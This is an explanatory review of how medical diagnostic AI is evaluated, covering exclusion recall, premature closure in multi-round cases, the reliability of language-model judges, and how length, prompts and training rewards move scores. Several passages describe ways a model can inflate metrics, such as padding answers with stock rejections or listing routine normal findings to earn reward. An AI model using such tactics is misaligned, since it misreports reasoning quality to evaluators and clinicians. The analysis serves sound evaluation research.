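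Llama3.1-8B's fall from 63.8 to 15.1 percent reflects its reasoning less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues explain that a model given the whole case often copies passages from it, which raises the match with the reference. Copying "no fever" into an answer would count as use even if the model drew no conclusion from it. The lists include clues against competing diseases, but these clues have no separate score.

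### Stopping a model from stopping

*EviDx* also includes a check that can refuse to let a model finish. It looks at what share of the record's sections the model has opened and at how uncertain the model is, measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one disease has all the probability and 2 when four diseases are equally likely. The check passes only if entropy is below a limit that rises as the search goes on.

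In one published case, a patient had intestinal bleeding from a Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the bowel that is present from birth. A scan designed to find such pouches missed it. Without the check, Ministral3-8B was misled by the negative result, which seemed to rule out the diverticulum, and gave a wrong diagnosis. With the check, the model tried to finish after opening 35 percent of the record, at an entropy of 1.16, just over the limit of 1.15. The check blocked this, and the model gave the right answer after reviewing more of the record.

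The case of the woman with the blood clot shows that a model can pass such a limit by being more confident, without seeing more evidence. Her differential after the X-ray has an entropy of 1.19, so a limit of 1.15 would require the model to gather more evidence. A more confident model that had seen the same evidence might give embolism 85 percent, dissection 8, heart attack 5 and pneumonia 2. That differential has an entropy of 0.82 and would pass. The second requirement might still make the model gather more evidence, but it only counts the sections the model has opened and doesn't check whether any of them could rule out dissection.

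The average benefit was modest. On the JAMA cases, adding the check led all seven models to make one to four more correct open-ended diagnoses per 100 cases, and raised the share of evidence that GPT-5.2 retrieved from 92.8 to 93.9 percent.

### Premature closure over several rounds

Premature closure is easier to observe when the model controls when it stops gathering evidence. Braitsch and colleagues designed their blood-cancer test to give the model this control. A haematologist wrote 20 complex cases from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, the early days in hospital, and a final round in which genetic results become available. The model requests one item of information per turn until it gives a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

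| Round | Average requests | Available information obtained | Diagnosis fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 48.7% |
| Hospital workup | 4.2 | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Final characterisation | 1.8 | 25.7% | 41.6% |

By the final round, the models were leaving three quarters of the available information unread, often including the genetic results that determine treatment. Correct diagnoses also fell because the reference answer becomes more specific each round. In one case, 29 models identified myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round. By the last round, the patient had leukaemia, and 26 of the 29 no longer got full credit. Many of their answers reflected the change but lacked the full subtype and risk group.

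Across the 32 models, those that obtained more of the information were also more accurate (correlation 0.69). Obtaining more information may have helped, but stronger models may also ask better questions and interpret the answers better. The study didn't test how many diagnoses would change if the models were given the results they hadn't obtained.

All 32 models scored lowest on the differential, averaging 43.6 percent compared with 66.6 percent for the diagnosis. The differential score compares lists of diseases, so it doesn't measure exclusion. The two are connected, though, because a model that doesn't consider a second type of leukaemia has no reason to request the test that would distinguish it from the first.

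Two of the published reasoning traces show how this happens:

- A 70-year-old man had a new lump on his ankle and was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which prevent infections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that he had HIV and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with it. He was HIV-negative, and the drugs were protecting him after treatment for a lymphoma that had now returned. The model never considered that other reason for prescribing them.
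- Qwen3 Next 80B first diagnosed a patient correctly with acute myeloid leukaemia, then switched to a rare subtype because of one weak marker on the cancer cells. Two other markers argued strongly against that subtype. The trace noted that the genetic test for it was still missing, but the model planned treatment for the subtype anyway.

The evaluators classed the first as anchoring, or sticking to an initial impression, and the second as confirmation bias, or attending only to supporting evidence. In both cases, the model settled on a disease even though an untested alternative explained the findings better.

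Braitsch and colleagues call premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing (ending the search at the first plausible explanation) the dominant failures, but Claude Opus 4.6, the language model that judged the traces, found errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluated traces (8.8 percent). It didn't count incomplete workups, missed findings or wrong diagnoses, because other parts of the study covered those, and it judged each trace only on the information the model had at the time. A model could therefore request one test, reason sensibly about the result and have no errors recorded. The 8.8 percent doesn't measure how often models stopped too early, and the unread results in the final round are stronger evidence that they did.

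### Better diagnoses with fewer tests

AI systems can still diagnose well when they have to search for evidence. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for physicians.

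Specialists, who would normally handle the hardest of these cases, did not take part. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the system's workups cost a third to a half as much as the physicians'. It also attributes most of the improvement in diagnosis to the underlying models and says OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

The reported scores cover whether the final diagnosis was right and what the tests cost. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also assessed requests for evidence, but not patient outcomes. No reported score measures exclusions, though the agents' debates may well have contained many good ones, since arguing over candidate diagnoses invites reasons against them. An accuracy of 83 percent doesn't show how many alternatives were still open when the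 system stopped, or whether it saved money by skipping tests that would have ruled them out.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had also reported accuracy and cost for an earlier version of the system, which correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of the journal's cases at a lower cost than physicians.

### Is a skipped test an error?

Tests cost money and time, and some carry risks, so a doctor shouldn't order every test that could add information. Whether to order one depends on how likely the disease is and how much harm it would do if missed. If a disease has probability p, finding it prevents harm B, and the test costs C in the same units, then a test that never misses the disease is worth ordering when

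$$p \times B > C$$

Suppose each test carries a penalty of 1 unit, missing a dissection carries 100 and missing pneumonia carries 10. After the X-ray, the woman's chance of dissection is 15 percent, so a scan of the aorta is worth 15 units. Her chance of pneumonia is 2 percent, so another test for it is worth 0.2. Skipping either test would leave an alternative diagnosis without final proof, but only skipping the scan would be an error, because the pneumonia test is worth less than its penalty.

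*DDx-TRACE* bases this distinction on physicians' labels, but the physicians often disagreed. Two of them gave the same label to 75.2 percent of the imaging steps, with a kappa of only 0.36, and most disputes were over whether a step was essential or optional. Senior physicians settled these disputes, but a model that skipped a disputed scan may have made a choice that one of the original physicians would have accepted.

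Another difficulty is that each hidden set of evidence corresponds to a figure or group of figures in the published case. Different types of MRI image can be separate sets, although a hospital usually takes several types in one session. A model could therefore lose credit for not separately requesting an essential examination that a single real order would have included. A sensible request also counts as unmatched if the original doctors never did the test or didn't publish it. The developers accept that such a request isn't necessarily inappropriate.

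Even so, the labels seem better than treating every early stop as efficient. GPT-5.4 Mini made only 1.5 requests per case and obtained 42.5 percent of the essential evidence. It seems unlikely that most of the remaining scans were optional. A longer search isn't necessarily better, though. MedGemma 27B made the most requests, 4.7 per case, but 54 percent of them matched nothing.

A fairer evaluation would ask the model, when it stops, why it isn't ordering the tests that could confirm or rule out the remaining diagnoses. An answer such as "Another test for pneumonia would not change her treatment" could earn credit. Evaluators could then reveal the results of the skipped tests and check whether the diagnosis or treatment should have changed. They would need to do this for many patients, because a scan that turns out normal may still have been worth ordering.

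## Whether graders notice what is missing

The accuracy of a recall score depends on how well the grader identifies missing steps. If a grader credits an answer with ruling out aortic dissection when it didn't, the score will be too high. Several studies have compared graders' decisions with clinicians', and graders did much better when they had a list of steps to look for.

### Why an omission is hard to detect

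To check the statement "the scan shows an intact aorta", a grader needs only that sentence and the scan report. To decide that an answer never rules out dissection, the grader has to read the whole answer, because the reason could be anywhere and in any words. The grader also has to decide how much a sentence may leave unsaid. Any of these invented sentences could appear in an answer about the woman with the blood clot:

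- "The aorta has a normal width and no tear." This gives the finding but doesn't name the disease.
- "Apart from the clot, the CT scan was normal." This implies an intact aorta, if the reader knows that the scan covered it.
- "The scan leaves no other explanation for her pain." This covers dissection without giving the disease or the finding.

A strict grader might reject all three as exclusions and a lenient one might accept all three, without either having misread the text.

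Language models also have a more basic difficulty with noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify what someone has removed from a document. The models performed poorly, and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, which supports the hypothesis that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, cannot act on text that is absent.

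*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies this explanation to clinical notes written by AI. A judge can quote a suspected fabrication but has nothing to quote for a suspected omission. In that study, 32.2 percent of suspected wrong doses and 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications survived verification, but only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions did. Placeholders can't help here, because inserting them requires already knowing what is missing.

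The best prompt from an automated search for better judge instructions made the judge go through items one by one. A list of reference steps works in the same way, because the judge checks whether each step is present instead of having to work out what is missing.

### Deleting steps on purpose

The most direct test of a grader is to remove steps from a text and see whether the score falls. Mittal and Arike (2026) did this in *C2-Faith* with 450 math solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They deleted 10 to 70 percent of the steps in the middle part of each solution, which meant one to six steps for a solution of median length (13 steps).

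Three models then scored the solutions' coverage from 0 to 4, using the scale Emmons and colleagues developed for reasoning traces. The models were given neither the original solution nor a list of expected steps. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores on the same scale, but it was given the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
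|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

The judges' scores fell as more steps were deleted, but they were too high at every level of deletion. The judges were also poor at identifying which solutions the deletions had damaged most. Among solutions with the same proportion of steps deleted, the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference was never above 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was about zero when 10 percent of the steps were missing.

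Wrong statements were easier to catch. When Mittal and Arike replaced one step with an illogical version and asked whether it followed from the steps before it, the judges flagged 83 to 95 percent of the faulty steps and 10 to 30 percent of sound ones. The judges did worse when they had to search a whole solution for the error. They identified the exact step in 56 to 68 percent of cases and reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the flawless solutions.

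These results may not fully apply to medicine. A reader can often fill in a missing line of algebra, so some of the generous scores may have been fair. GPT-4.1 set the reference scores, and a human might have set different ones. Jiang and colleagues drew on this work for their proposed rubric and note that nobody has validated it on clinical text. It is most relevant to graders who simply ask whether an explanation is complete.

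### Giving the judge a list

Zhou and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores when it didn't have the experts' list of steps. They also checked which scores were closer to the experts' own. The comparison included five text-similarity scores, which measure how closely an explanation matches the reference in wording or meaning. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean no relationship.

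| Method | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity scores | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

The judge ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order as the experts did when it had the list, but its scores were almost unrelated to theirs when it didn't. Grading with the list took the judge 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, whereas the experts needed about 62 hours.

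But the average can look good even when many individual decisions are wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that experts agreed with 85 percent of the credits the judge gave, and that the judge credited 84 percent of what the experts credited. The errors went in both directions, so they partly cancelled out in the average.

The judge overlooked an estimated 32 percent of the steps missing from the explanations of MedGemma-27B, the model with the highest recall. Out of every 1,000 reference steps, the experts found 759 in the model's explanations and considered the other 241 absent. The judge credited 92.2 percent of the 759, or 700. Those 700 made up 90 percent of all the steps it credited, so it must have credited about 778 in total, including 78 of the 241 that the experts considered absent.

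| | Med42-70B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall according to the experts | 45.3% | 75.9% |
| Recall according to the judge | 48.2% | 76.9% |
| Present steps the judge missed | 12% | 8% |
| Absent steps the judge credited (estimated) | 17% | 32% |

The estimate assumes that the agreement figures count individual steps pooled across all questions. This seems reasonable, because the estimate gives judge scores within one percentage point of the published ones for both models. For MedGemma-27B, the judge's average was off by only one point even though the judge apparently overlooked about a third of the missing steps.

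### What 90 percent accuracy can hide

Qiu and colleagues had four people check GPT-4o's grading decisions on MedR-Bench, using 100 sampled cases for each part of the grading. They found GPT-4o 98 percent accurate on efficiency, 99 percent on factuality and 90 percent on completeness. Only completeness requires the grader to look for something that may be missing from the graded model's text.

An accuracy of 90 percent is less impressive when most of the steps are present, and it does not show how many omissions GPT-4o detected. Suppose the sample contained 100 steps and 80 were present, which is close to the average completeness on this benchmark. A judge that credited every step would be right 80 percent of the time without detecting any omissions. If GPT-4o's ten errors were all credits for absent steps, it detected only half of the 20 omissions, but if they were all present steps that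 it failed to find, it detected every omission.

Wu and colleagues asked one physician to check o4-mini's decisions on 89 reference steps from 33 cases. The physician agreed with 84 (94 percent), and all five errors were in the same two cases. The average case had 2.7 steps, so o4-mini probably got most of the decisions in those two cases wrong. Errors clustered like this have little effect on an average over hundreds of patients, but they can make one patient's score meaningless.

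Both checks may also have been too favorable to the judge, because people were reviewing decisions it had already made. Someone who sees that the judge marked "present" may look for a sentence that justifies it. The experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues graded the explanations themselves, which is a fairer test.

The samples are also small for measuring how often a judge overlooks omissions, because only absent steps count toward that rate. If a judge credits 5 percent of absent steps, evaluators would need about 460 absent steps to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' whole sample had 89 steps, many of them present.

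### How judging errors change a comparison

Suppose a judge credits a share *a* of the absent steps and misses a share *m* of the present ones. If the true recall is *r*, then

$$\text{Reported recall} = r(1-m) + (1-r)a$$

If a judge credits 5 percent of absent steps and misses 10 percent of present ones, it will score a model with a true recall of 60 percent at 56 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) and a model with a true recall of 90 percent at 81.5 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05). The 30-point difference between the models then appears as 25.5 points. With these error rates, every difference shrinks to 85 percent of its true size, and a model with perfect recall scores 90 percent.

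If the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking survives and evaluators can recover the true value:

$$r = \frac{\text{reported recall} - a}{1 - m - a}$$

For a reported recall of 56 percent, the corrected recall is 0.51/0.85, or 60 percent. But the correction requires both error rates, which can't be calculated from a single accuracy figure like those for MedR-Bench and MedCaseReasoning.

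The error rates may also differ between models, as the estimates for Med42-70B and MedGemma-27B suggest. Suppose the judge above reports a recall of 56 percent for a terse model whose true recall is 60 percent. A second, more fluent model has a true recall of 55 percent. If its style leads the judge to miss only 5 percent of the steps it includes and to credit 20 percent of those it omits, its reported recall is 61 percent, five points higher than that of the better model.

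Wrongly credited steps inflate measured recall most when true recall is low, because more steps are absent and could be credited by mistake. The next table keeps the share of missed steps at 10 percent.

| True recall | Reported, if the judge credits 5% of absent steps | Reported, if it credits 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 34% |
| 60% | 56% | 62% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 83% |

A model that ruled out only a fifth of the expected alternatives could therefore appear to rule out a third. On thorough answers, the more lenient judge raises the score only from 81.5 to 83 percent, so evaluators who had checked it only on such answers would hardly notice the problem.

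### Passing a poor differential

Some judges grade against a general rubric instead of a list of steps. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on answers that medically trained people had already marked as failing. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, wrote the answers when diagnosing 40 rare cases. Each case came in five versions, from the full text to one without most of the important clues.

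Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, including the diagnosis, the differential and the clarity of the writing. For the differential, an answer gets 0 if it states a single diagnosis without justification and 1 if it systematically evaluates three to five alternatives. The work took about 1,000 hours and produced 5,600 scores.

Ajmal M. and colleagues then collected 142 failures, meaning answers that humans scored 0.25 or lower. The judges received the case, the rubric, the answer and the correct diagnosis. A judge passed a failure if it gave the answer 0.75 or higher. Two judges gave a few invalid responses, so their totals are slightly lower.

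| Judge | Failures passed |
|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (89%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (57%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (48%) |

GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5 percent of wrong diagnoses, but it passed 97 percent of the answers that had failed on differential reasoning. The published percentages are consistent with a group of about 33 such answers, of which it would have passed 32.

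Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute this to fluent writing that looks like sound reasoning. It may also be partly because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the correct diagnosis but no list of the alternatives that a good answer should have ruled out. The same judge agreed well with experts on MedThink-Bench when it had their reference steps. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the sharp drop that Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the steps.

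The test contains only failures, so it can't show whether a stricter judge would also fail good answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B passed only a third of the reasoning failures, which might mean it judges better or just gives lower marks overall. All four judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might do better.

### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge may favor its own answers or those of a related model, perhaps because their style is familiar. In CLExEval, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave its own answers an average of 0.882, while the other judges gave them 0.786. GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers 0.907, compared with 0.856 from the others.

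Ajmal M. and colleagues call this self-preference, but HuatuoGPT-o1-8B passed every failing answer for which it gave a valid score, regardless of the answer's source. A judge that scores all answers leniently will also score its own above the other judges' average. To isolate self-preference, researchers would have to check whether the judge's scores exceed that average by more for its own answers than for other models' answers.

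Similar overlaps occur in the recall benchmarks. On MedR-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the reference steps and graded o3-mini, another OpenAI model. For completeness, o3-mini came fourth out of five, which suggests it had no large advantage, but its true rank is unknown. The simplest safeguard is to grade the same answers with judge models from two or three developers and check whether the ranking changes.

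### When clinicians disagree

Validation studies treat clinicians' decisions as correct, but clinicians disagree with each other. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) had four kidney specialists score four models' reasoning on nine cases. The specialists worked independently, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2.

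Their intraclass correlation was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.46. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. The figure is for the average of all four specialists. The corresponding value for one specialist is

$$\frac{0.36}{4 - 3 \times 0.36} \approx 0.12$$

One specialist's score would therefore be a poor standard for testing a judge on this task. Low agreement may reflect careless grading, but the statistic also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect.

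The raters in CLExEval agreed much more closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.802. They had calibrated their scoring beforehand, and removing clues from the cases probably made the answers differ more in quality. But even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement in a validation, cited by Jiang and colleagues, of the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, a rubric for medical trainees.

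Checking whether a listed step is present should be easier than rating reasoning as a whole, but graders must still choose between a strict and a lenient reading. If two clinicians agree on 90 percent of steps, a judge that matches one of them 90 percent of the time may be as good as a second clinician. Wu and colleagues can't tell whether this is so, because their check used only one physician.

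Agreement figures from different studies also can't be ranked against each other, because the studies use different statistics. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that some report simple agreement rates, others kappa or other chance-corrected statistics, and others several kinds of correlation. A judge that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still overlook many omissions.

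### No separate test for exclusions

None of these studies reports how accurately a judge detects missing exclusions, rather than missing steps in general. The closest is CLExEval's result for differential reasoning, but that score also covers how many alternatives an answer considers, and its set contains only failures.

*MedCaseReasoning* offers indirect evidence, because its reference lists seem to consist mostly of exclusions. If the 89 steps in the physician's sample were typical, the 94 percent agreement mostly concerns exclusions. However, the physician checked whether the model's trace had considered each step. A trace could arguably meet that standard by rejecting the right disease for a different reason than the reference gives, as the trace about the transplant patient did with tacrolimus.

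Judges seem reliable at the simpler task of identifying the diseases an answer names. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed several tasks, including extracting the diagnoses in a differential. A clinician who checked the results found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 on every task.

Researchers could use the method Mittal and Arike used for mathematics to test whether judges notice missing or unsupported exclusions. They would start with answers that contain sound exclusions and make two altered copies of each. For the woman with the blood clot, one copy would omit everything about dissection. The other would keep "Dissection is unlikely" but omit the intact aorta. A judge that credits the first copy with excluding dissection has overlooked the omission, and one that credits the second has accepted a rejection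 without a reason. Clinicians would still need to confirm that nothing else in the altered answers rules out dissection.

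## What raises the scores: longer answers, prompts and training

A model's completeness score can rise because the model tests more alternative diagnoses, or because it writes more text that happens to match the reference. Longer answers, prompts that require alternatives, and further training can each raise the score in either way.

### Longer answers

Wu and colleagues found that models with longer reasoning traces recalled more of the reference reasons on MedCaseReasoning (r = 0.79, p = 0.0196). That p-value corresponds to a sample of only eight models, some of which are retrained versions of others. Models built for long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, may also know more medicine than the small models in the comparison, so the correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning itself improved recall.

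Length can raise recall even when the reasoning gets no better. Suppose each statement in an answer has a 5 percent chance of matching any given reference step, independently of the others. For an answer with k statements,

$$\text{Expected recall} = 1 - 0.95^k$$

Expected recall is 40 percent for an answer with 10 statements, 64 percent for one with 20 and 87 percent for one with 40. Recall rises even though the reasons in the longest answer are no better chosen than those in the shortest.

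On MedR-Bench, Alibaba's QwQ had the lowest efficiency of the five models (71.20 percent) but the highest completeness among the open models' written answers (79.97 percent). Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its verbosity. Its lead in completeness was larger when the models worked from the results of a single round of test requests, where it scored 66.9 percent and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 54.9 percent.

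However, QwQ doesn't separate its thinking from its answer, so the judge saw both. DeepSeek-R1's separate trace scored 67.6 percent on the same task and was more efficient than QwQ's text (88 against 77 percent). QwQ's lead may therefore reflect how much of its reasoning the judge could read. Reasoning can also be more complete without being less efficient. With all the test results supplied, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat QwQ on completeness and was 96 percent efficient.

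A fairer test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. On ClinMM-Bench, GPT-5's recall was only two percentage points higher at medium reasoning effort than at minimal effort, though the text given to the judge may not have included all of the extra reasoning.

### Padding an answer with stock rejections

Exclusion recall can be inflated in the same way. Suppose a model has learned to add the same twelve rejections to its answer for every patient with chest pain. For the woman with the blood clot, three match the reference steps excluding pneumonia, heart attack and dissection. Four more, such as "Tuberculosis is unlikely because she has no fever," fit her record but add little. The other five, such as "Shingles is unlikely because she has no rash," cite findings that nobody recorded.

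The table shows what happens when the model adds all twelve to the first answer about her, which gave four supporting findings and no exclusions.

| Measure | First answer | With twelve stock rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Step recall | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Exclusion recall | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Efficiency | 4 of 4 (100%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Statements that fit her record | 4 of 4 (100%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

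The nine statements that contribute nothing to the diagnosis lower the efficiency score, provided the judge recognises them as irrelevant. Checking each statement against the patient's record reveals the five invented findings, which MedR-Bench's factuality score might miss because it relies on web pages.

Even these companion measures don't show whether the model used the scan to reject dissection. Only a test with an altered scan report could show that, because a model repeating a stock rejection would probably still write that the aorta is intact after the change.

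### Prompts that demand alternatives

The simplest way to get more exclusions is to ask for them. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built a more elaborate version, in which several copies of a language model play medical specialists:

1. One copy proposes three possible diagnoses.
2. Each specialist picks out findings that support a diagnosis and edits them, for example by changing "fever present" to "no fever".
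3. The system measures how far each edit changes the model's confidence.
4. The specialists discuss the case over several rounds. If fewer than 75 percent of them agree at the end, a judge chooses one of the three original diagnoses.

The method gave all seven models tested their highest average accuracy, on three sets of 80 to 100 cases. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 13.2 percent over ordinary step-by-step prompting, and m1-7b-23k by 2.2 percent. On 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning, removing the editing step reduced Llama's correct diagnoses from 13 (43.3 percent) to 7 (23.3 percent).

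Two physicians also compared 12 pairs of explanations, each pairing the new method with step-by-step prompting. Both diagnoses were right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half, so differences in accuracy can't explain the ratings. The physicians trusted the new method's explanation more in 66.7 percent of their comparisons and the step-by-step explanation more in 16.7 percent. They judged the new method's reasoning complete 79.2 percent of the time, more often than the step-by-step reasoning. They also found that the new method gave more detailed reasons for ruling out diseases while being more concise, which suggests that length doesn't explain the ratings either.

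Not everything improved. The physicians also counted signs of bias in the explanations:

| Problem | New method | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | 4 | 3 |
| Excessive investigation | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong causal attribution | 4 | 7 |

Omission bias usually means preferring inaction to action, so the first row isn't a count of missing reasoning steps. The physicians also found factual errors in 37.5 percent of their ratings of the new method.

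Both physicians co-wrote the paper, and 12 pairs is a small sample. The comparison also lacks an obvious control, a single model told to cite a finding from the record when rejecting each alternative diagnosis. That prompt might provide much of the same benefit at a fraction of the cost.

The edits test whether a finding supports a diagnosis, not whether it distinguishes that diagnosis from others. In one published case, a man with a fatal brain haemorrhage had fluid in his lungs. Removing the pink, frothy secretions from his record changed the model's confidence that the brain injury had caused the fluid, so one specialist treated them as important evidence. Another treated the same secretions as evidence for a lung injury caused by a transfusion, so they did little to separate the two diagnoses. One of the specialists did recognise the secretions as a shared feature, and the system eventually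 reached the right diagnosis by considering the brain haemorrhage and its timing.

The confidence measure has a flaw too. Its formula is

$$\text{Gap} = |P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{edited}}|$$

where the second probability belongs to whichever diagnosis the model gives after the edit. Suppose an edited scan report changes a model's answer from embolism at 97 percent to dissection at 97 percent. The gap is zero, even though the scan decided the diagnosis. The system partly corrects for this with a separate score for how different the two diagnoses are.

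### Fine-tuning on doctors' reasoning

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on MedCaseReasoning's training cases. Each model first rewrote the numbered reasons from the case reports as continuous prose, without adding information, and was then trained to produce that prose. Each model did its own rewriting so that a stronger model's medical knowledge would not enter the examples.

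The table gives scores before and after training, in percent. The last two columns are for 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that Wu and colleagues did not use in training. MedReason-8B is a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B already trained on artificial medical reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct in ten attempts | NEJM, ten attempts | NEJM, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
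| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4 → 48.6 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 12.3 → 25.2 | 7.0 → 12.9 |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 → 52.2 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 29.5 → 34.8 | 16.9 → 17.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 48.5 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 21.2 → 30.8 | 7.0 → 16.9 |

The paper's abstract reports average relative gains of 29 percent in accuracy and 41 percent in recall. Its results table reverses these figures, with average gains of 29 percent in recall and 41 percent in ten-attempt accuracy.

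LLaMA's recall rose by only 3.4 percentage points, and most of that increase could come from how Wu and colleagues chose which attempt to score. They scored a correct attempt whenever the model had one. If LLaMA's correct attempts contained 21 percentage points more of the reference reasons than its wrong ones, both before and after training, the 14.7-point rise in the share of cases with a correct attempt would alone add 3.1 points to recall. Under the same assumption, this effect would account for only 2.9 of Qwen's 16.2 points and 2.5 of MedReason's 11.5, so those two models probably did write more of the expected reasons.

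The trained models may have learned new medical facts, a habit of discussing alternatives, or both. The training text and the test references came from the same extraction process, which favored exclusions, so a model could gain recall by learning what such lists usually contain. LLaMA's trace about the transplant patient illustrates this risk. After training, it recalled all three reference reasons, but it also ruled out liver rejection with an argument that supported that diagnosis.

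Some of the gain in diagnostic accuracy carried over to the NEJM cases, which came from another source, but MedReason's single-attempt accuracy barely changed. Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy on these cases, so it is unknown whether the models also gave better reasons.

### What the rewards pay for

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A process reward scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, used one to train a model that interprets chest X-rays. They evaluate its reasoning with three measures:

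- Factuality is the share of the model's observations that agree with the radiologist's report.
- Completeness is the share of the reference observations that the model includes.
- Effectiveness is the share of the model's observations that match the reference reasoning.

The reward covers factuality, a correct final answer and the right output format. Completeness and effectiveness are used only for evaluation. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the factuality reward raised the average of factuality, completeness and effectiveness from the original model's 0.349 to 0.512, and adding that reward raised it to 0.525. The average doesn't show whether completeness rose.

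The factuality rule also lets a model raise its score by listing routine normal findings, because an observation that the report doesn't mention still counts as correct if it describes something normal or the absence of disease. A model with two correct observations and one wrong one scores 67 percent. Adding five normal findings that the report omits could raise its score to 88 percent. Many of those findings would be true, but they might be irrelevant to the question.

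One published reference explanation states that the heart is normal in size, the lungs have no significant opacity, and fluid in the lungs is unlikely. Yet its final answer, which is marked as correct, is the option that lists an enlarged heart, a lung opacity and fluid in the lungs. A model trained on examples like this could learn to write exclusions that have no bearing on its diagnosis.

Sun and colleagues trained MentalSeek-Dx, a psychiatric model, with three rewards. The first is for the right category of disorder. The second depends on where the correct disorder appears in the model's list: 1 point for first place, 0.75 for second, 0.5 for third, 0.25 for fourth and nothing below that. The third, called the differential diagnosis reward, checks only whether the final disorder is correct, so a model can earn all three without giving a reason against any alternative.

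The examples of reasoning mattered more than these rewards. The larger version began with 29.9 percent accuracy on specific disorders. Fine-tuning without explicit reasoning steps raised this to 47.4 percent, and fine-tuning on examples that grouped symptoms, proposed disorders and compared them raised it to 64.5 percent. Reinforcement learning added the last 5.6 points, bringing accuracy to 70.1 percent. Twelve medical experts, who didn't know which model had written each explanation, rated this model's differential reasoning above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. The improvement in exclusion may therefore be real, but it probably came more from imitating the examples than from the reward.

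*CasePlay* (2026) applies its quality rubric to questions instead of answers. One model writes multiple-choice questions from case reports, and another answers them without seeing the reports. The question writer receives a higher reward when its questions require several clues, deeper reasoning and plausible wrong options. Its reward also peaks when the answering model gets a question right half the time. The answering model receives a reward only for choosing the correct option.

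This design could encourage the model to really test alternatives, because ruling out plausible options helps it find the right one. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 66.2 percent, and accuracy on LiveClin, a set of questions about patient cases, rose from 66.0 to 72.3 percent. Without the rubric, the average reached only 64.3 percent. In a separate comparison, training on questions that scored well on the rubric made answers longer and slightly more accurate, while training on randomly chosen questions made them shorter and improved accuracy less. Answers can therefore become both longer and more accurate even when training doesn't directly reward length. But the benchmarks measure only accuracy, so the gains don't show that the explanations became more complete.

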